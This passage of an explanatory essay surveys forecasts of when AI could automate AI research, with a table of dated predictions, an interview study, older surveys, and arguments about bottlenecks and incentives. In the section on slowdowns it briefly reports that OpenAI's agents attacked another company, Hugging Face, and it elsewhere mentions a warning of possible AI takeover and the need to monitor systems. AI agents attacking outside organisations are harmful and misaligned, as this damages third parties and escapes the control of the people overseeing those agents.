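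The forecasters looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion. The evidence for the revision is uncertain too, because METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3 times, and Anthropic had withheld most of the data behind its estimate. In August the forecasters judged uplift to be well behind the *AI 2027* scenario, but in November they put AI's contribution to the pace of progress five months ahead of it. These two quantities are closely related, so much of the change probably came from new evidence about what was already happening inside one company.

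All these dates also assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. The AI Futures Project has made its forecasts on this basis since August. Before that, some of its forecasters made this assumption, but the group hadn't settled the matter. If the model gives a milestone a 60 percent chance of arriving by a certain date, and there is a one-in-three chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that, the overall chance is 40 percent. Lifland and colleagues call for such a slowdown, so if they persuaded companies and governments, the milestones would arrive later than they calculated.

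## How far away do researchers think it is?

Among people who publish dates, the most common view in late 2026 is that AI will be able to take over AI research within about one to five years. In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, some forecasters made their dates much earlier. Sceptics expect the process to stall, or its effects to take decades, and few of them name a year. Forecasters are also dating different events, so two forecasts with dates years apart may be compatible.

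### The current dates

The AI Futures Project publishes the most detailed dates. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead each make a forecast, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Halstead's probabilities from August. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimates the chance that an AI system could build its own successor without people. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports a second, earlier date from the same essay. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company is doing against its own targets.

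In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, explains why he recently changed his mind. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews several new forecasts and adds one. Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculated how fast an automated loop might accelerate, and they also estimate the date of an earlier stage. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, sets out a sceptical view.

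| Who | Milestone | Date or probability | When stated | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Coding: Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 | April 2026 | No settled assumption about slowdowns |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project | Coding: Automated Coder | Median mid-2030 | April 2026 | No settled assumption about slowdowns |
| Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* | Coding: Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | August 2026 | Development as fast as is feasible |
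| OpenAI | Research: an "intern" | September 2026, which OpenAI says it met | October 2025 | Works under human direction |
| OpenAI | Research: an automated AI researcher | March 2028 | October 2025, repeated September 2026 | A target; works under human supervision |
| Chan and colleagues | Research: projects that take people months | Mid-2028 | 2026 | Single projects, not all of AI research |
| Greenblatt | Research: full automation | Slightly under 30% by the end of 2028 | April 2026 | Made before METR's assessment |
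| Clark | Research: AI that could build its successor alone | 30% by 2027, at least 60% by the end of 2028 | May 2026 | Based on public information |
| Lifland and colleagues | Research: Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | Research: Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | November 2026 | A slowdown would delay it |
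| Patel | Research: AI as good as the best human AI researchers | A couple of years, possibly a couple of months | November 2026 | None stated with the date |
| Lifland and colleagues | All fields: AI better than top experts at nearly every task | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Patel | All fields: AI at least as good as the best experts | By 2030, possibly in 2027 | November 2026 | Follows automated AI research |
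| Narayanan and Kapoor | Wider effects: a transformed economy | Decades | April 2025 | AI spreads about as slowly as earlier technologies |

Several of the research milestones fall short of a closed loop. OpenAI's automated researcher would still have human supervisors. The Superhuman AI Researcher comes closer, but a company with one might still keep some people who added something useful. Clark's milestone is a system that could plausibly build its successor, so it could be reached even if no company let the system try.

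Clark calls this a reluctant view. If both figures refer to the end of the year, they imply that a system that hasn't arrived by the end of 2027 has about a 43 percent chance of arriving during 2028. They also leave up to a 40 percent chance that it arrives after 2028 or never. Clark's company, Anthropic, gives only "20XX?" as the date when the loop closes in its own history of the process, and adds that this isn't inevitable.

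Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project may disagree less than the table suggests, because "likely" means more than 50 percent and Mowshowitz's figure is not far below 50. If nobody slows AI development down, Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028.

People also use "superintelligence" for different levels of ability. Patel uses it for AI that at least equals the best human experts in every field, while *AI 2027* uses it for AI that far surpasses them, which might take longer.

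None of these forecasts includes a calendar date for robots that build more robots, industry that runs without people, or molecular manufacturing. Writers on those subjects mostly give intervals that start from an uncertain date. Amodei's five to ten years of rapid progress in biology start with the arrival of powerful AI, and Binder's yearly doubling starts only once machines can do all human work. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, but this is a warning about risk, not a forecast of when industry will change.

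### Did OpenAI get its research intern?

*Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) describes OpenAI's target for 2028 as an AI that handles research projects from start to finish. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its target for an AI research intern "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

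In OpenAI's own data from the previous six months, people had to step in to direct the system at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This is consistent with the claim, since human interns also need help. But OpenAI chose the definition and made the measurements, which it describes as preliminary.

OpenAI found that its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human labour. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as more than three days of research output for each day its researchers work. But the figure measures running time, so an agent that ran all night and found nothing would still raise it.

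Meeting the first target is weak evidence that OpenAI will meet the second. Kahn explains that an automated researcher would have to set its own research questions, but in August high-level planning made up a minimal part of what OpenAI's agents wrote. The agents may be able to plan, since researchers may have kept that work for themselves because they enjoy it or don't trust the agents with it, but OpenAI has published little evidence of that ability.

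### Interviews with 25 researchers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, from PhD students to professors. Three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Field and colleagues found some interviewees through papers and conference workshops on self-improving AI, and the rest through personal contacts and recommendations.

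Most of the group took the idea seriously. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Seventeen expected roughly the same sequence: AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of a research project, and finally runs the whole research cycle. Their predictions diverged after that point. Sixteen gave technical reasons to doubt that growth would be explosive, so many evidently took the idea seriously while also having these doubts.

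The sharpest divide was between companies and universities. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics' views varied more, and several thought it would require a conceptual breakthrough. The company researchers all said they discussed the subject regularly at work, with their leaders' encouragement. By contrast, one PhD student said that most AI researchers don't even think about the problem.

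The study gives no average date because none of its 14 main questions called for a year. One company scientist did describe a way to estimate one. The scientist assumed that time horizons would double every four months and guessed that they would reach 40-hour tasks after five more doublings, in about April or May 2027. If GPT-6 Astra can complete a working week's worth of tasks, as reported, AI reached that point more than half a year early.

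Field and colleagues invited 182 people, but only 14 percent took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. Recruitment also favoured people who had already written about self-improvement or belonged to the same networks. One researcher identified the themes alone, and Claude sorted the answers into the categories used in the comparisons. The interviews are useful for learning how researchers reason, but they can't show what share of the profession holds each view.

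### What larger surveys found

AI Impacts, a research group, has run much larger surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 of them. They asked some respondents to consider roughly this argument: if AI systems did nearly all research and development, their improvements would speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years.

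Participants rated how likely the argument was to be broadly correct, on a five-step scale from "quite unlikely" to "quite likely". Slightly more than half chose "about even chance" or higher, compared with about half in 2016. Many AI researchers therefore consider an intelligence explosion plausible, but most do not confidently expect one. The question assumed that AI already does nearly all the research, so the answers cannot be used to estimate when that will happen.

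In another part of the survey, participants did give dates, and their answers depended heavily on the wording. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two events should happen at nearly the same time. The forecasts are 69 years apart, so many participants can't have had a settled view.

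Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked in 2012 and 2013 how quickly superintelligence would follow once machines could do most jobs as well as a typical person. The median answers from 170 people were a 10 percent chance within two years and a 75 percent chance within thirty. Patel and the AI Futures Project now expect a much shorter gap, partly because they start counting from AI that is already excellent at AI research.

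All of these surveys predate the coding agents that changed forecasters' minds in 2026. The estimates shifted by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, in the year after ChatGPT appeared, so the old dates are a poor guide to what the same people would say today.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Good's guess of 1978 was the first of several early dates. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, but they did not have it by 2023. He also wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, which could still prove right. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has said since 1999 that machines will match human intelligence by 2029. In 2005 he predicted that the "singularity", his term for a merger of human and vastly greater machine intelligence, would come in 2045.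 For most of the time since 1999, many researchers thought 2029 was far too early, but some of the dates in the table are now even earlier.

In 2011 and 2012 the blogger Alexander Kruel asked 37 experts in AI and related fields when AI would be roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Among those who gave full numerical answers, the median estimates were a 10 percent chance by 2025, 50 percent by 2035 and 90 percent by 2070. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50 percent chance by 2028.

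Kruel also asked how likely a human-level AI was to modify itself into something vastly more intelligent within hours, days or five years. Legg thought the people who built such a machine would probably be the ones to raise it well above human level, and that it might improve itself after that. He said this self-improvement could be very fast or might be impossible. So far, his view that people would make the first improvements fits the evidence better than the idea of a program that suddenly starts rewriting itself.

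The *AI 2027* forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later. When the story appeared in April 2025, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, was 2030. The group's model at the time gave December 2028, and Lifland had added time to allow for undiscovered mistakes.

By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. In February 2026 they calculated that, if progress continued at the same pace, the story's leap from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By April both had moved their Automated Coder medians about a year and a half earlier. AI Futures Project explains that time horizons had kept growing fast with new models. Kokotajlo now expected horizons to double every four months and Lifland every four and a half, down from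 the five and a half months both had used before.

In August Kokotajlo gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. In November every forecaster in the group thought it would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland's forecast changed even more, since in April his median was mid-2030 for a milestone that requires only coding.

Forecasters should change their minds when they learn something surprising, and this group published its changes in both directions, so the reversals aren't evidence of carelessness. But the group's date moved by more than two years in seven months. It could move again, and a few months of disappointing results might make it later.

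In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

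Todd's rule gives a rough way to adjust a company's target. In October 2025, OpenAI gave itself 29 months to build an automated researcher. If it takes one to three times that long, the researcher will arrive between March 2028 and early 2033. This estimate applies a rule about six-month predictions to a much longer period, and it assumes that an automated researcher can be built at all.

Older forecasters had no measurements of machine ability to extrapolate from, so their failures are only weak evidence against forecasts that do. Recent successful forecasts concern test scores and products a year or so ahead, but nobody has yet checked the accuracy of a prediction about what happens after AI takes over AI research. Experience with other technologies doesn't settle the matter either. Ramez Naam foresaw the boom in solar power and batteries long before most people did, but he is sceptical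 about recursive self-improvement, as *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) explains.

### Can AI learn to choose good research?

Researchers still disagree to some extent when they mean the same milestone. Fifteen of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce ideas in any quantity.

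A PhD student in the study made the best case for later dates. The student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are enormously valuable, but experts with decades of experience struggle to pick out the valuable ones in advance. Often nobody can recognise a breakthrough until it has worked, so developers have little data for training a model to recognise one. A model that learns from published research will also tend to learn what is typical of it, rather than what makes the rare exceptions valuable.

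People who expect earlier dates can answer that much AI research doesn't need rare insights. A professor in the same study described it as a huge search through the choices that go into training a model, and saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. One company scientist thought the crucial threshold was a model's ability to judge its own answers, because researchers' time would then stop limiting progress. Patel changed his mind partly because he saw how fast AI improved in fields where a computer can check the answers, and considered what this implied for AI research.

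Both arguments may be right about different parts of the work. Most gains in software efficiency have come from small changes that researchers can test quickly, and the case for early dates is strong for that kind of work. In a closed loop, AI also has to choose which large, expensive projects to attempt, with no person to correct it. Someone who doubts that AI will soon have the judgement to make those choices can still expect AI research to become several times faster by 2028.

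### Will something else hold it up?

Eleven of the interviewees mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. The best argument for expecting such limits to matter is that they may not show up in past trends. Faster coding helped a great deal while researchers spent much of their time writing code. But OpenAI itself expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and thinks computing power may become a more important limit as others are removed. A forecast that assumes the gains from automated coding will continue could therefore give too early a date.

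The best reply is that the recent trend already includes many delays. Anthropic's models improved faster in 2026 even though its researchers had to wait for chips, repeat failed experiments and check Claude's work. By one of the AI Futures Project's calculations, continuing at the recent pace would produce a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Anyone who expects a later date has to explain why progress would slow. A shortage of chips for experiments could slow it, but researchers don't yet know how severe the shortage would be.

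Safety could also limit progress. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Halstead suggests that AI systems may gain technical skill faster than they become honest and reliable, which would make them less useful to companies than their test scores imply. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects progress to depend increasingly on whether companies can monitor their systems with confidence. According to Kahn, Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common.

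A slowdown has to be broad to delay recursive self-improvement by much. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks after its agents attacked another company, Hugging Face. It later restricted where the Astra model could run. Over the following week, the computing power used for this kind of training on models of Astra's class fell by 59 percent, but researchers moved other work onto the freed chips, which offset about 85 percent of the decline.

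Narayanan and Kapoor make the strongest argument that AI's effects outside the companies will come late. They point out that inventing a technology, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt it are separate steps, and that adoption is slow. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the way people worked. But an AI company can use its own automated researchers without waiting for anyone else to adopt them, so the argument is weak evidence about when the loop will close, though it is good evidence about the economy. It would be consistent to expect the loop to close in 2028 and the economy to take until 2060 to change beyond recognition.

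People who expect faster change reply that AI, unlike electric motors, can do some of the work of adoption itself, for example by redesigning a factory or training its staff. Nobody has tested this on a large scale.

### Who benefits from an early date?

AI companies need investors, and the prospect of an imminent intelligence explosion is attractive to them. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic was about to go public, at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion, when METR published its estimate of the company's acceleration. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that the companies have to keep raising billions of dollars and showing revenue growth. The AI Futures Project has a different motive, because its forecasters want an industry-wide pause and early dates make one seem more urgent.

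Academics have incentives too. One academic in the study said that raising the subject at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher said that academics worried about losing funding. Another participant described scepticism as part of academic culture, where failing to criticise an idea can look like ignorance.

The best argument for the company researchers' view is that they have seen more. One said that people inside the companies remember what the models could do two and four years ago, and the arguments that progress would stop, which turned out to be false. They also work with models that outsiders can't use. The academics can answer that their field has heard confident promises for decades, and that people who have staked their careers on fast progress are poor judges of it.

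Even if everyone is honest, the views of researchers at AI companies and universities will tend to diverge. Participants in the study noted that researchers who believe strongly in rapid progress often leave universities for the companies. Each group then hears mostly from people who already agree, so a consensus within either group is weaker evidence than the number of people in it would suggest.
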